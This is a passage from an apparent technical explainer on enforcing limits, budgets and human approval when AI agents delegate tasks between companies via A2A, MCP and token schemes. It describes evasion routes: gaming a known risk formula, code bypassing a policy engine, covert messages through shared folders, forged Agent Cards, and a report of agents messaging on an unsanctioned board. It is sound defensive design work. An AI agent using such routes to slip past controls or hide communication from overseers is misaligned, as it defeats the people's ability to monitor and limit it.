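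Their policy function therefore has four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes and a record that all the organisation's agents share. The shared record matters if one of B's agents reads the address and another sends the report. The function returns the probability that the next step breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

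If several policies apply, the authors combine their results as follows:

```
score = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ...
```

With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the risks are independent. For example, two policies that react to the same address would count one risk twice. The organisation decides at what score to block a step, change it or ask a person.

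B wouldn't need to reread the agent's full history before every step, because most rules need only a few values, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read, whether a person has approved the task and how many steps it has taken. In one of the sample policies, the risk of sending data outside rises with the sensitivity of what the agent has read. The work is conceptual and reports no experiments. It also assumes that every step passes through the policy engine, but an agent that can write and run its own code may be able to bypass the engine.

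### Testing a check that remembers

In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) tested a check that takes earlier requests into account. Fernandez's protocol, which is unrelated to IBM's Agent Communication Protocol despite sharing its initials, checks an agent's identity, its capability token and a risk score, then approves the request, sends it to a person or denies it. An approved action gets a single-use token and a signed log entry. If any internal component fails, the protocol denies the action.

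In the main test, one agent made 500 identical transfer requests, each with a risk score of 35. The limit for automatic approval was 39, so a version with no memory approved all 500. The version with memory added 15 points to the score once the agent had repeated the request three times within five minutes, and another 20 after more than ten requests in a minute. It approved two requests, sent eight to a person and denied three. It then blocked the remaining 487 because three denials trigger a cooling-off period.

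Fernandez gave every request the same timestamp, so the test doesn't cover agents that spread their requests out. In another test, an attacker who knew the scoring formula got every request approved. Each new agent identity also starts with a count of zero, so 100 agents could make 200 approved transfers. The protocol can also block legitimate requests. In an earlier version, 11 harmless data reads caused an unrelated transfer to be denied instead of sent for human review. Fernandez fixed this by counting requests separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource.

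A decision took between 739 and 832 nanoseconds with all data in memory. This isn't comparable with the Open Agent Passport's 53 milliseconds, because that figure includes looking up the passport, signing the decision and handling the web request. Storage was the slow part. In a test with 500 agents, the system handled about 376,000 requests a second in memory but only about 2,300 with the records in Redis, a separate database. Grouping the database calls raised the Redis figure to about 4,200. The protocol also has 73 signed test cases, 51 of which a correct implementation must reject. Fernandez wrote the protocol and ran the performance tests on a single machine, so independent results would be valuable.

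To enforce A's budget, B's software has to keep a running total of the money committed, because the protocol's score counts requests. As with replay checks, the software has to check and record each commitment in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two of B's servers could each find that B has committed €1,200 and each approve another €500, bringing the total to €2,200.

### Messages outside the checked channel

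All these checks assume that agents communicate through a controlled channel. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* that any resource one party can write to and another can read, such as a shared folder, cache or dataset, may serve as a message channel, whatever its owner intended.

Suppose B and C share a folder for customs documents. B's agent writes in a remarks field, "Regular customer, keep the address on file." C's agent reads the field and keeps the address past A's deadline. The agents send no A2A message, so a gateway has no envelope to inspect, and the tool that saves the document records a permitted file write. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

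The architecture includes a sample policy for detecting such a channel. It requires a person to approve the next write to a resource if more than five parties have written to it within 24 hours, others have read what they wrote, and the resource's stated purpose isn't collaboration. This might catch many agents using a cache as a message board, but it would miss B and C because there are only two of them. The authors, who all work at the company SuperAgentX AI, present these rules as proposed extensions and have not validated them.

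They also state that their system's guarantees apply only to operations that pass through an enforcement point. Even a deny-by-default rule has no effect on a route that bypasses enforcement. They recommend listing every route through which an agent can affect anything outside its boundary, then marking each as checked, blocked or an accepted risk. B could put the shared folder behind its gateway and block its agent's direct internet access, but an old email link to a haulier might have to remain an accepted risk.

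## Keeping limits in force when a task is passed on

C receives its request from B, so A's limits reach C only if B passes them on. B might drop or loosen a limit, through a bug or deliberately, so C needs a way to detect this.

### How the terms combine

The rule for a chain of agents is attenuation: an agent that passes on authority may narrow it but never widen it. Different terms need different operations:

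```
actions(C)     = actions(B) ∩ actions B asks for
expiry(C)      = min(expiry(B), expiry B asks for)
steps(C)       = steps(B) − 1
obligations(C) = obligations(B) ∪ obligations B adds
```

B's values are those in A's envelope. If `steps(B)` is 0, B may not delegate. Permissions shrink along the chain, while obligations such as deletion accumulate.

| Term | A's envelope for B | What B asks for | What applies to C |
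|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | book, request-clearance | request-clearance | request-clearance |
| Commit before | 10:15 | 10:10 | 10:10 |
| Further steps | 1 | – | 0 |
| Obligations | Delete the address by 10:00 tomorrow | Report the customs reference to B | Both |

If B had asked for 10:30, C's deadline would have been 10:15. If B had added "amend-declaration", the intersection would have removed it. If B had set its own deadline for deleting the address, C would have had to meet both, so the earlier one would have applied.

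Accumulated obligations can conflict. Customs law may require C to keep the declaration for years, and the declaration may contain the customer's address, which A's rule requires C to delete. C should tell B about this conflict before accepting the address, because no later step can remove A's rule.

The intersection also needs a shared vocabulary. A's purpose is "delivery-booking", but C's software may support only "customs-clearance". If C required an exact match, it would refuse a legitimate request. The envelope format therefore has to define which purposes and actions count as part of others.

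C can apply these formulas only if it can see what A allowed. B could sign a new envelope for C and put A's signed envelope inside it:

```
{
  "id": "env-b-2210",
  "issuer": "b.example",
  "recipient": "c.example",
  "operation": {"actions": ["request-clearance"]},
  "data": [{
    "item": "customer-address",
    "deleteBefore": "2026-10-08T10:00:00Z"
  }],
  "cost": {"currency": "EUR", "maxTotalCents": "12000"},
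  "commitBefore": "2026-10-07T10:10:00Z",
  "delegation": {"furtherSteps": 0},
  "parent": { (A's signed envelope for B) }
}
```

C verifies both signatures, confirms that A addressed the inner envelope to the company that signed the outer one, and checks that no term in the outer envelope is wider than the matching term in the inner one. C would otherwise see A's whole budget in the inner envelope, so A should use salted hashes, as AP2 does, to let B hide the amounts.

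No existing standard defines such a nested envelope. Token exchange, transaction tokens and macaroons each do part of the job.

### Token exchange records the chain but doesn't enforce it

IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, lets a service swap one token for another. B's agent sends an authorization server the token it received from A's side, together with a token that proves its own identity, and names C as the audience. The server returns a new token for C, which could contain:

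```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://c.example",
  "sub": "order-desk@a.example",
  "scope": "request-clearance",
  "exp": 1791367800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.b.example",
    "act": {"sub": "https://agent.a.example"}
  }
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the person or organisation behind the request, and the expiry is 10:10 in Unix time. The outer `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent now acting, and the nested `act` claim identifies the agent before it. A longer chain would have more levels, with the first agent at the deepest one.

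C can therefore see that the request began with A's agent. However, under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", and C must not consider them in access decisions. C could count the levels to check A's limit of one further delegation, but refusing a request on that basis would break this rule. The limit would need its own top-level claim, and the standard doesn't define one. The nested entries can't hold A's original deadline either, because an expiry time has no meaning inside `act`.

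A can control who receives its authority. A `may_act` claim in A's token can name B's agent as a permitted actor, and the authorization server can refuse the exchange for anyone else. But the standard only suggests limiting scopes and lifetimes to protect against abuse, so the server's own policy determines whether C's token is narrower than B's.

Several drafts from 2026 try to make the chain more reliable. According to the IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), which covers A2A and MCP, token exchange has no standard way to preserve and validate the path across several exchanges. Its successor, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), defines six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the path. Under the April version, a profile can make the nested actors authoritative, so C could act on them. *OAuth Actor Profile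 for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that different kinds of token represent the same actors differently. All three drafts concern who took part, so A would still need somewhere to put its money and data terms.

### Transaction tokens stop at the company's edge

A booking may also pass through several of B's own systems, such as its gateway, a pricing service and a shipping database, and each one needs A's terms. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a short-lived signed token that can carry them.

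B's gateway sends the access token from A's request to a token service inside B's company. The service checks it and issues a transaction token containing a unique transaction ID, the principal, a narrow scope and details that must stay the same throughout the chain. B could include A's ceiling and deadlines in those details. Each service validates the token and passes it on unmodified in the `Txn-Token` HTTP header. A faulty pricing service can't raise the ceiling without invalidating the signature.

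The token service may replace a token during the chain. It may reduce the permitted actions but must not expand them, and it must reject a request if it can't determine the original token's scope. The rule for time is looser. The service can't replace an expired token, but it may give a replacement a later expiry than the original. It may also issue the first transaction token with a longer life than A's access token. If B relied on the token's expiry, A's 10:15 deadline could become 10:20, so B should copy the deadline into the fixed details and have the booking system check it there.

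*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a version in which the service replaces the token each time one agent hands work to another. The principal and the original actor stay fixed, and a separate claim records the current agent's context. This would suit a freight company that runs several agents.

None of this reaches C, because a transaction token names one trust domain (a group of systems under common security controls) and no system outside that domain may accept it. For a call to another company, Tulshibagwale and colleagues point to a separate draft on chaining identity across domains. C then has to decide whether to trust a token issuer it doesn't control.

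Transaction tokens are not yet a standard. Tulshibagwale and colleagues published version 11 of the draft on 30 July 2026. The IETF's OAuth working group has reached consensus on it and plans to send it in December to the IESG, which approves internet standards.

### Macaroons let a holder add limits but not remove them

With token exchange and transaction tokens, B needs a server to issue a narrower token, but B can narrow a credential called a macaroon by itself. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents it as an improved web cookie to which anyone can add restrictions, called caveats.

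The construction uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. A chooses a root key `k`, which it keeps secret, and computes:

```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "delivery budget for order 20417")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action is book or request-clearance")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time is before 10:15")
```

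Each code serves as the key for the next one. A sends B the three texts and only the last code, `s2`. B then narrows the macaroon for C:

```
s3 = HMAC(s2, "action is request-clearance")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time is before 10:10")
```

C receives all five texts and `s4`. When someone presents the macaroon to A, A starts from `k`, recomputes the codes in order and compares the result with `s4`. It also checks that every caveat holds.

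If C deletes the 10:10 caveat, the remaining texts lead to `s3`, which C doesn't have and can't derive from `s4`. Changing the text of a caveat fails for the same reason. Chained HMACs make a caveat easy to add and impossible to remove (Hacking Distributed, 2014). B can still drop the restrictions it added itself, because it has `s2`, but it can't drop A's.

An agent normally ignores an A2A extension it doesn't recognise, whereas the checker of a macaroon should refuse a request if it doesn't recognise a caveat or can't establish that the caveat holds.

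The main drawback is that checking a macaroon requires the root key. C has to ask A to check it, because with the key C could create any macaroon it liked. This works for charges to A's budget, where A has to take part anyway, but it's less suitable for showing an outside company what A allowed. A macaroon also works for whoever holds a copy, so unless a caveat names the permitted holder, C could pass it to a fourth firm unnoticed. Caveats are tested only when someone uses the macaroon, so they can't test whether C deletes an address the next day.

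Madden (2024) combines macaroons with OAuth by using standard token fields, such as scope, audience and expiry, as caveats. When a service queries the issuer about a token, the reported expiry is the earliest of the original and any that a holder added, which is the `min` rule above. The design also supports discharges, which are extra macaroons from another service. A could add a caveat that requires a discharge from its approval service, which could issue one automatically for charges up to €500 and refer larger charges to a person. Madden also lists reasons not to use macaroons, including the lack of a formal standard.

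| What has to hold for C | Token exchange | Transaction token | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wider actions | If the server's policy ensures it | Yes | Yes |
| No later expiry | If the server's policy ensures it | No, a replacement may last longer | Yes |
| One step fewer | No standard claim | No standard claim | Only with a caveat that names the holder |
| Deletion of the address | No standard claim | B can include the rule as a detail | A caveat can't test it |
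| Use between B and C | If C trusts the issuer | No | If A checks each use |

### Why a shared budget breaks the rule

A's limit of one further delegation restricts how many times work can be passed down, not how many agents B can pass it to. B may delegate one part of the work to C and another to a haulier, as long as neither delegates again.

Suppose B has already spent €1,400 of the €2,000 on freight, with a person's approval. That leaves €600, and B gives C and the haulier a limit of €600 each. Neither limit is wider than B's own, so both envelopes pass the attenuation check. C then spends €450 and the haulier spends €450:

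```
C:        450 ≤ 600 and 450 ≤ 500    allowed
haulier:  450 ≤ 600 and 450 ≤ 500    allowed
together: 450 + 450 = 900 > 600      €300 too much
```

A owes €2,300, and nobody asked a person about the last €900. A's envelope applies the €500 threshold to the combined costs of one shipment, but neither company could see the other's charge.

Intersection fails here because money is used up and permission isn't. If B gives two agents permission to read the order, neither agent's reading leaves less for the other. If B gives both agents the same €600, each payment reduces what the other may safely spend. The condition that matters is on the sum:

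```
spent so far + every delegate's spending ≤ 2,000
```

No delegate can check this from its own envelope, even if B signed it properly. The same problem affects IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), a draft that sets a maximum number of accesses for a group of agents and requires each member's maximum to be no higher than the group's. If the group may make ten calls and each of three members may also make ten, every token satisfies that rule, but together they allow thirty calls unless something counts the group's total use.

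B can solve the problem in three ways.

B can split the €600 that remains before it delegates, for example into €300 for each agent. The agents' limits then can't add up to more than €600, and neither agent has to contact anyone before it spends. But one agent can run short while the other has money left. If C needs €450 and the haulier needs only €100, C has to stop at €300 even though they need only €550 in total.

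With reservation, each agent asks B to hold an amount before it commits any of A's money. C reserves €450, which leaves €150, so B refuses the haulier's request for another €450. When C pays, B turns the hold into a recorded cost, and if C's plan changes, B releases it. Each hold needs an expiry, or an agent that crashes could block the money indefinitely. But B must not release a hold while C can still use it to commit A's money.

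A **central ledger** is a single record of spending, kept by A or by a payment company acting for A. Every agent has to check the ledger and record its own spending there in one indivisible step. This also works when A has given part of the same budget to another freight company that B knows nothing about. The drawbacks are that no one can book anything while the ledger is unavailable, and that A can see what C charges B.

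| | C and the haulier each want €450 | C wants €450, the haulier €100 | Who has to be reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, €300 each | Both fail | C fails | Nobody |
| Reservation with B | The first succeeds | Both succeed | B |
| Central ledger | The first succeeds | Both succeed | The ledger |

Reservation is the best choice for this delivery. Only B may delegate, so B sees every request for money, and only B and C see C's prices. A central ledger becomes worthwhile if A allows longer chains or splits one budget among several companies. A could then use macaroons, since every charge would go to the holder of the root key.

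Reservation and a central ledger both need shared, up-to-date records. Tulshibagwale and colleagues note that these records aren't always available when a service runs as several copies.

### How a request for approval reaches a person

Suppose freight costs €300 and B has given C a limit of €120 for clearance. At 10:08, C learns that customs requires a €520 inspection. This exceeds both C's limit and A's €500 threshold, so neither C nor B may agree to it.

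C's agent moves its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and normally has to attach a message explaining what it needs. B's agent sees the paused task and, because B is working for A, can move its own task to the same state. A's agent then asks a person at the order desk. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes this as a chain of paused tasks. The chain works only if C opened a task, since a stateless message can't pause.

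AGNTCY notes that the approver sees both the original objective and the specific action that now needs permission, and that neither is enough on its own to make a judgment. A person who sees only "inspection, €520" can't tell whether the delivery is worth the €520.

But the approver depends on B's account of C's question. If B rewrites the message, A might read €620 where C wrote €520. C should therefore sign a structured request that includes its task ID, the amount and the reason, and B should pass it up unchanged. A also needs C's task ID because an approval tied to B's task wouldn't identify the work C wants to do.

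A can also reply without approving. Agents should accept messages on a paused task, so A could ask for a cheaper inspection or refuse.

Unless the parties have arranged otherwise, C has to receive the approval directly, over a secure channel outside A2A, rather than back down the chain. This keeps B from seeing the credential, which is A2A's term for whatever represents the approval. C may then resume at once without telling B, so B has to keep following C's task to learn that work has restarted.

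If the parties agree to send the credential through A2A messages instead, the specification recommends encrypting anything sensitive and binding the credential to C, the agent that requested it, so that no other agent can use it.

AGNTCY presents this pause as an addition in version 1.0, but Google's May 2025 documentation already included a state called `auth-required`. In that version, the client obtained the credential and sent it in a later message.

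### What A2A leaves undefined about the answer

The working draft of A2A declines to define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the approval. For the inspection, this leaves four questions:

- **Scope:** does the approval cover a second inspection if the first is inconclusive?
- **Representation:** what does C receive, and how does its software check it?
- **Validity:** how long does C have to use it?
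- **Revocation:** can A withdraw it if the customer cancels the order?

The answers have to come from C's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an A2A extension. Whoever builds C's agent also has to define how it identifies the approved operation and checks the approval before acting. Leaving these choices open has led to incompatible software.

MuleSoft, which makes integration software, has a gateway that pauses a task using its own data format, `authChallenge`, and accepts an access token inside an A2A message. The Rust library in Docs.rs' *a2a-rust 0.1.0* uses a different convention that includes a web address for the user to visit, an authentication scheme and a list of scopes. In A2A Project's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension*, the agent requests a verifiable presentation, a signed proof of facts about the client. An agent that supports one of these formats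 may not understand a request in another.

Some software doesn't treat the task as paused. Google Cloud doesn't count `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` among the states that end a task, but AG2, a framework for building agents, groups it with its errors for ended tasks. The error includes the task, so B's developers can catch it and carry on. If they handle it like the other errors in that group, B will tell A that clearance failed, and nobody at A will see the question.

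### When the authority expires during the wait

The person at A is in a meeting and approves the inspection at 10:40.

| Time | What happens | Authority still valid |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A sends B its envelope | B until 10:15 |
| 10:03 | B sends C a narrower one | B until 10:15, C until 10:10 |
| 10:08 | C pauses and asks for €520 | Both |
| 10:09 | B pauses and asks A | Both |
| 10:10 | C's authority expires | B only |
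| 10:15 | B's authority expires | Neither |
| 10:40 | The person approves | Only what the new approval grants |

Both tasks are still paused at 10:40 because A2A does not link a task's state to the expiry of the authority behind it. B's agent may see the job as ready to resume.

The approval covers only the inspection. B no longer has authority to book the freight, and C no longer has authority to file the clearance. If A's approval service sends C a credential that is valid until 10:55, C could pay for an inspection of goods that B isn't allowed to ship. That would also break the attenuation rule, because C's authority would outlast B's.

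A should instead issue a new envelope to B, with the inspection approved and a new deadline, and B should derive a new envelope for C from it. B must also check that its freight quote is still valid. If B uses transaction tokens internally, it needs new ones based on a new access token, because its token service may not replace a token that has expired.

The new envelope must not reset the budget. If agent B booked the freight for €300 before the pause, a new envelope with a ceiling of €2,000 would let total spending reach €2,300. Agent A could lower the ceiling to €1,700, or refer to the old envelope and require B to keep counting from €300.

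B could stop the clock while it waits, leaving seven minutes at 10:08, and still book at 10:47. But A set the 15-minute limit because it might place the order with another carrier, and that risk continues during the pause. A longer original deadline has the same disadvantage. If A expects slow approvals, it's better to ask C for all likely charges before starting the clock.

If no one answers, A's envelope requires B to refuse the booking. B should then end its own task and try to cancel C's, so that an approval the next day doesn't restart either task.

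### From an A2A request to an MCP tool call

Once B has valid authority, its agent books the shipment by calling a tool over MCP. The call could look like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 88,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_shipment",
    "arguments": {
      "order": "20417",
      "weightKg": 18,
      "deliverTo": "(customer address)",
      "priceCents": "30000"
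    }
  }
}
```

Unlike the A2A message, this call names its operation, so B's access rules can match `create_shipment`. But most of A's terms are gone.

| A's term | What the tool receives |
|---|---|
| Operation and order | The tool's name and the order number |
| €2,000 in total | The price of this booking, but no running total |
| Approval above €500 | Nothing that shows whether a person approved |
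| Commit before 10:15 | Nothing |
| Purpose | Nothing |
| Delete the address within 24 hours | The address, but no deadline |
| On whose behalf | Usually the identity of B's agent, not A |

B's server can check the total, the approval and the deadline before it allows the call. The deletion rule is harder to enforce because it has to stay with the address. Once `create_shipment` copies the address into a shipping database, the database has no record of the rule, and the A2A task that contained it may already have ended.

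B can pass the terms to a tool in a few ways. If the tool belongs to B, the call can include a transaction token with A's deadlines in its fixed details. MCP also allows extra metadata on a call, but as with A2A, the receiving software has to be built to handle it. The most dependable way to pass on the address's deadline is to give the tool a required `deleteBefore` argument and store the date in the same database row as the address. B's ordinary code should fill in that argument from the verified envelope, because a language model might omit it or write a different date. A tool run by an outside company can't accept B's transaction token, so that company would need to agree separately to delete the address.

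AGNTCY points out that the same approval could appear as `input_required` in MCP and `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` in A2A. The MCP status belongs to the optional Tasks extension, which both sides have to support, and a tool sets it when it needs a decision. A2A has a separate state for ordinary missing input, such as a postcode. If B's software doesn't distinguish approvals from missing input when it translates between the protocols, it might pass an approval question to the language model, which could answer yes.

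*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into four sets: the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A rule on `create_shipment` covers the tool and part of the action. It doesn't cover whether B's agent may use the address to estimate the customer's income, and neither an A2A message nor an MCP call has a standard field for such a limit. The paper also recommends an audit record entry for each handoff between agents. The delivery would need one for the handoff from A to B and another for B to C. B should also add an entry for the tool call, because that call puts the address in the database.

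Neither protocol has a standard field for the customer's consent. A's purpose field implies that the customer agreed to a delivery, but B and C can't see what the customer accepted or whether that has changed. If the customer withdraws consent after a task has ended, A can't add the withdrawal to that task. A has to open a new task to tell B, and B has to do the same for C and for every outside tool that received the address. B can do this only if it kept a list of the recipients.

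## Knowing whose policy it is across organisations

Suppose B has never dealt with A and has no contract with it. A's envelope arrives with a valid signature and a `did:key` identifier, which together prove only that the holder of that key wrote the terms. Before B books a €420 delivery and sends A the bill, it needs to know three more things:

- Which organisation controls the key?
- May that organisation speak for the principal that the envelope names?
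- Does B accept that organisation as an authority on these terms?

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, A might rent its purchasing agent from a software company whose key signs the envelopes. B could be certain that the key belongs to that company and still not know whether the company may spend A's money. Even if A confirms that it may, B still has to decide whether to give credit to A, a retailer it has never heard of.

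Whether B should accept a term on A's word also depends on what the term covers. A can set its own budget and decide how long B may keep the address of A's customer. But if the envelope included a claim that A holds an export licence, B would want confirmation from the authority that issues such licences.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

An Agent Card is the operator's own description of an agent. Signing the card and checking the signature are both optional, and AG2's *Card Signing* describes them as independent settings, so B may sign a card that A never verifies. A would then have no protection against a forged card like the one in Ghumare's attack, which could lead A to send the customer's address to another host.

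To verify a card, A's software reads two values that come with the signature. The `kid` value identifies a key, and `jku` gives the web address of the key set that contains it. According to the guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, the software fetches that key and checks the signature over the card's standard form. Because the address arrives with the card, the card's author chooses it. If A's software accepts any address, a valid signature proves only that the author controls the keys at that address.

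A therefore needs a rule from outside the card, such as accepting keys only from b.example. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, lists what such a rule has to cover: which issuers A accepts, how it obtains their keys, which algorithms it allows, and what it does when someone revokes a key or card.

All of this protects A, but B also needs to verify who A is. A is the client here, so A2A doesn't require A to publish a card. A could publish one anyway and sign it with the key that signs its envelopes. B would then know that the card and the envelope have the same author, but not that the author is retailer A.

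### A2ABreak's analysis of the specification

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether A2A 1.0 is secure when everyone follows it. The paper assumes that all parties obey every requirement and recommendation and turn on every optional safeguard, including card signing. The attacker is an authenticated participant who also follows the rules, so the findings concern gaps in the specification, not bugs in software.

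The researchers used language models to extract 929 statements from the specification, of which 283 describe how an exchange moves from one state to another. They used these to build a finite-state machine (a map of the possible states and the events that connect them) with 37 states and 76 transitions. The models searched this map for missing checks, then tried to refute each candidate against the specification. Five runs produced 17 candidates, and 16 survived the automated check. Three authors reviewed these 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevent them.

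That gives a precision of 73.3% (11 of 15). The paper's other headline figure is an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that a method finds. At this precision, the score implies a recall of 100%, but the reviewers judged only the tool's own candidates, so the score doesn't measure how many weaknesses the tool missed. It may well have missed some, because in a test on 14 other protocols it recovered 104 of 108 known states but only 210 of 297 known transitions. The map clearly helped, though, since none of the nine weaknesses that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed from the specification alone passed the same checks.

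The 11 findings fall into four groups.

| Group | What the specification lacks | What it could mean for the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and claims (3) | Proof that an agent has the skills it lists; a rule for which card-signing keys to trust; the original principal's identity after a delegation | A sends the address to a firm that can't book deliveries, or C can't tell that A is behind B's request |
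| Access and authority (4) | An owner for each conversation context; limits on what an approval covers; an end to streaming when access ends; protection against changes between a check and an action | Another of B's customers sees or influences A's booking |
| Integrity of results (1) | A check on artifacts that arrive in pieces | A receives a corrupted customs document |
| Availability (3) | Verification of notification addresses; detection of circular delegation; a time limit on paused tasks | The booking waits indefinitely |

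Lotfi and colleagues describe repairs for three of these gaps in detail. The server would record which client created each context and refuse other clients unless the owner shares it. To preserve identity, a signed token would name the original principal and the chain of agents, much like the delegation tokens in the previous section. Each request for authorisation would have to include this token, and the resulting credential would work only for the agent that needs it.

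For skills, a third party would sign a statement that ties one skill to an agent's identity, its key and a validity period. Clients would take the third party's key from their own trusted list, never from an address in the card. A customs authority could then attest that C's agent offers clearance, though this wouldn't guarantee the agent's behaviour. The researchers also built formal models of these three gaps. In each model, the security rule failed under A2A's existing protections and held with the repair.

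How serious the findings are depends on whether one sees what A2A leaves unspecified as a flaw. The specification deliberately leaves authorisation to implementers, but the study counts this as a gap because the handover is vague. A finding therefore means that a server can follow A2A and still lack protection. B's server may still have it, since B can already record who owns each context. The study didn't test any running A2A software. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they rate as most severe, on contexts and lost identity, to the A2A project, and say they are working with its Technical Steering Committee on changes to the specification.

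### A client identity that B can look up

Under OAuth, a partner normally has to register A's agent before the agent can log in. Someone creates an account at the partner's authorization server, exchanges a secret and manages it. AGNTCY notes that this must be done for each agent at each partner, so a retailer with three agents and five carriers would need 15 registrations. The requirement also prevents an agent unknown to the partner from placing a first order without registering.

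Client ID Metadata Documents remove that step. The client's identifier is an HTTPS address, and the authorization server fetches a description of the client from it. A's could look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://a.example/agents/purchasing",
  "client_name": "Retailer A purchasing agent",
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "private_key_jwt",
  "jwks": {"keys": [ (A's public key) ]}
}
```

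A's agent proves that it holds the matching private key, so A and B don't need a shared secret. If the envelope's `did:key` contains the same public key, B also knows that whoever controls a.example wrote the terms.

But controlling a domain doesn't prove a company's identity. A writes the `client_name` itself, and anyone could register a similar domain and publish the same name. The document also doesn't show that the order desk may spend €2,000. According to AGNTCY, the proposal was still an Internet-Draft in August 2026. MCP's authorization specification of July 2026 already recommends it for clients with no prior registration, so B is more likely to support it.

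### Agent Badges

AGNTCY's Agent Badge adds a statement about who published the agent. It is a verifiable credential, a signed set of claims that others can check without contacting the issuer. The claims are the agent's definition, which for an A2A agent is an exact copy of its Agent Card.

A would first obtain an identifier for its agent, usually from the identity provider it already uses for staff, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. The identifier leads to a second document, `ResolverMetadata`, which contains the keys and addresses B needs to verify anything the agent signs. A publishes the badge to an Identity Node, a server where B can retrieve it even if B has never dealt with A before. If A's agent is only a client and has no card, the badge can contain a description in AGNTCY's own format instead.

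B can use the badge to verify that a particular issuer published this agent. AGNTCY says that trusting the issuer is a separate decision, which matters because it also accepts self-issued identities. If the badge names its issuer as "Retailer A", B still has to check that the issuer's key belongs to Retailer A, instead of checking the agent's key. Signing the card's contents also doesn't make them true. If A issues its own badge, the skills in it are still A's claims about itself. The badge also has no standard place for a spending limit.

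### Presenting a credential during the task

B could instead ask A for proof from somebody B already trusts. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) describes how this works with the company's own OID4VP extension, covered in the previous section. OID4VP (OpenID for Verifiable Presentations) is part of a family of standards for issuing and showing digital credentials.

1. B's agent declares the extension on its card.
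2. When A's booking arrives, B's agent pauses the task in `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and attaches a request that lists the facts it needs and may limit which issuers it accepts.
3. A's agent finds a matching credential in its own store or passes the request to the digital wallet on an employee's phone.
4. A's side returns a signed presentation that includes a one-time value from B's request, so nobody can reuse it for another task.
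5. B checks the signatures and the facts, then resumes the task or rejects it.

For the delivery, B could ask for two credentials. One, from a business register, would show that A is a registered company. The other, from A, would state that the order desk may commit up to €2,000 for freight. The second is the most direct evidence that someone may speak for A, and B can rely on it once the first has identified A. DSR contrasts such facts with an OAuth token, which specifies what an agent may access but not what qualifications it has.

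B needs a list of issuers it trusts, and somebody has to maintain that list, but B doesn't need a connection to each issuer. B also has to link the presentation to the envelope, because they are separate signed objects. Otherwise the proof could be about A while the terms came from someone else. The simplest way to link them is to require the credential to name the key that signed the envelope. If the credential is in a wallet on someone's phone, the check also uses some of A's 15 minutes.

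The extension lets a remote agent question a client, so B can check A, but A can't use it to check B before sending the address.

In April 2026, DSR Corporation said its next goal was to have the extension accepted by A2A as experimental. The A2A project's own copy is now labelled experimental. To become official, the extension still has to mature and win a vote of the Technical Steering Committee. DSR says two open-source implementations exist.

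### Sharing authorization information across domains

A's systems already record what the order desk may spend, but B's authorization server can't access those records. AGNTCY points to an Internet-Draft, Cross-Domain AuthZ Information Sharing for Agents, on how such information could pass between organisations. The draft was still in progress in August 2026, so A and B couldn't treat it as a stable format. A finished standard would save them from inventing their own, but B would still have to decide whether to trust A's server, and on a first order it would have no history with A on which to base that decision.

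### SAGA puts both agents under one provider

The approaches so far leave B to collect evidence about A. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both companies register with the same organisation, called the Provider. An outside identity service confirms who each user is, and each user then registers agents and cryptographic keys. The Provider has therefore already vouched for A's agent when it contacts B's.

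B's user also gives the Provider a contact policy, a list of who may contact B's agent and how often. A rule for A might be:

```
{"agents": "*@a.example:purchasing", "budget": 5}
```

The budget counts one-time keys, which B's user uploads in advance. When A's agent asks to contact B, the Provider finds the most specific matching rule. If A has keys left, the Provider gives A's agent B's address and one key. The two agents use the key to derive a shared secret, and B's agent issues an encrypted token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. A's agent then contacts B directly and attaches the token to each request. With five keys and ten requests per token, A's agent can send 50 requests before B's user has to renew the budget.

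Each new token requires a trip to the Provider, so the added time is:

```
overhead = (round trip to Provider + 7 ms) × ⌈requests ÷ requests per token⌉
```

Cryptography accounts for the 7 milliseconds. In the test, the two agents were in Asia and Europe, the Provider was in the western United States, and each token allowed ten requests. SAGA added 0.165 seconds, about 0.6% of the running time of the shortest task. A larger quota per token means fewer trips, but it also gives a compromised agent longer to do damage.

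Syros and colleagues also tested SAGA against eight kinds of misbehaving agent. It stopped seven outright, including agents with expired or stolen tokens. The eighth had a valid token and got through until the token expired, as the design intends.

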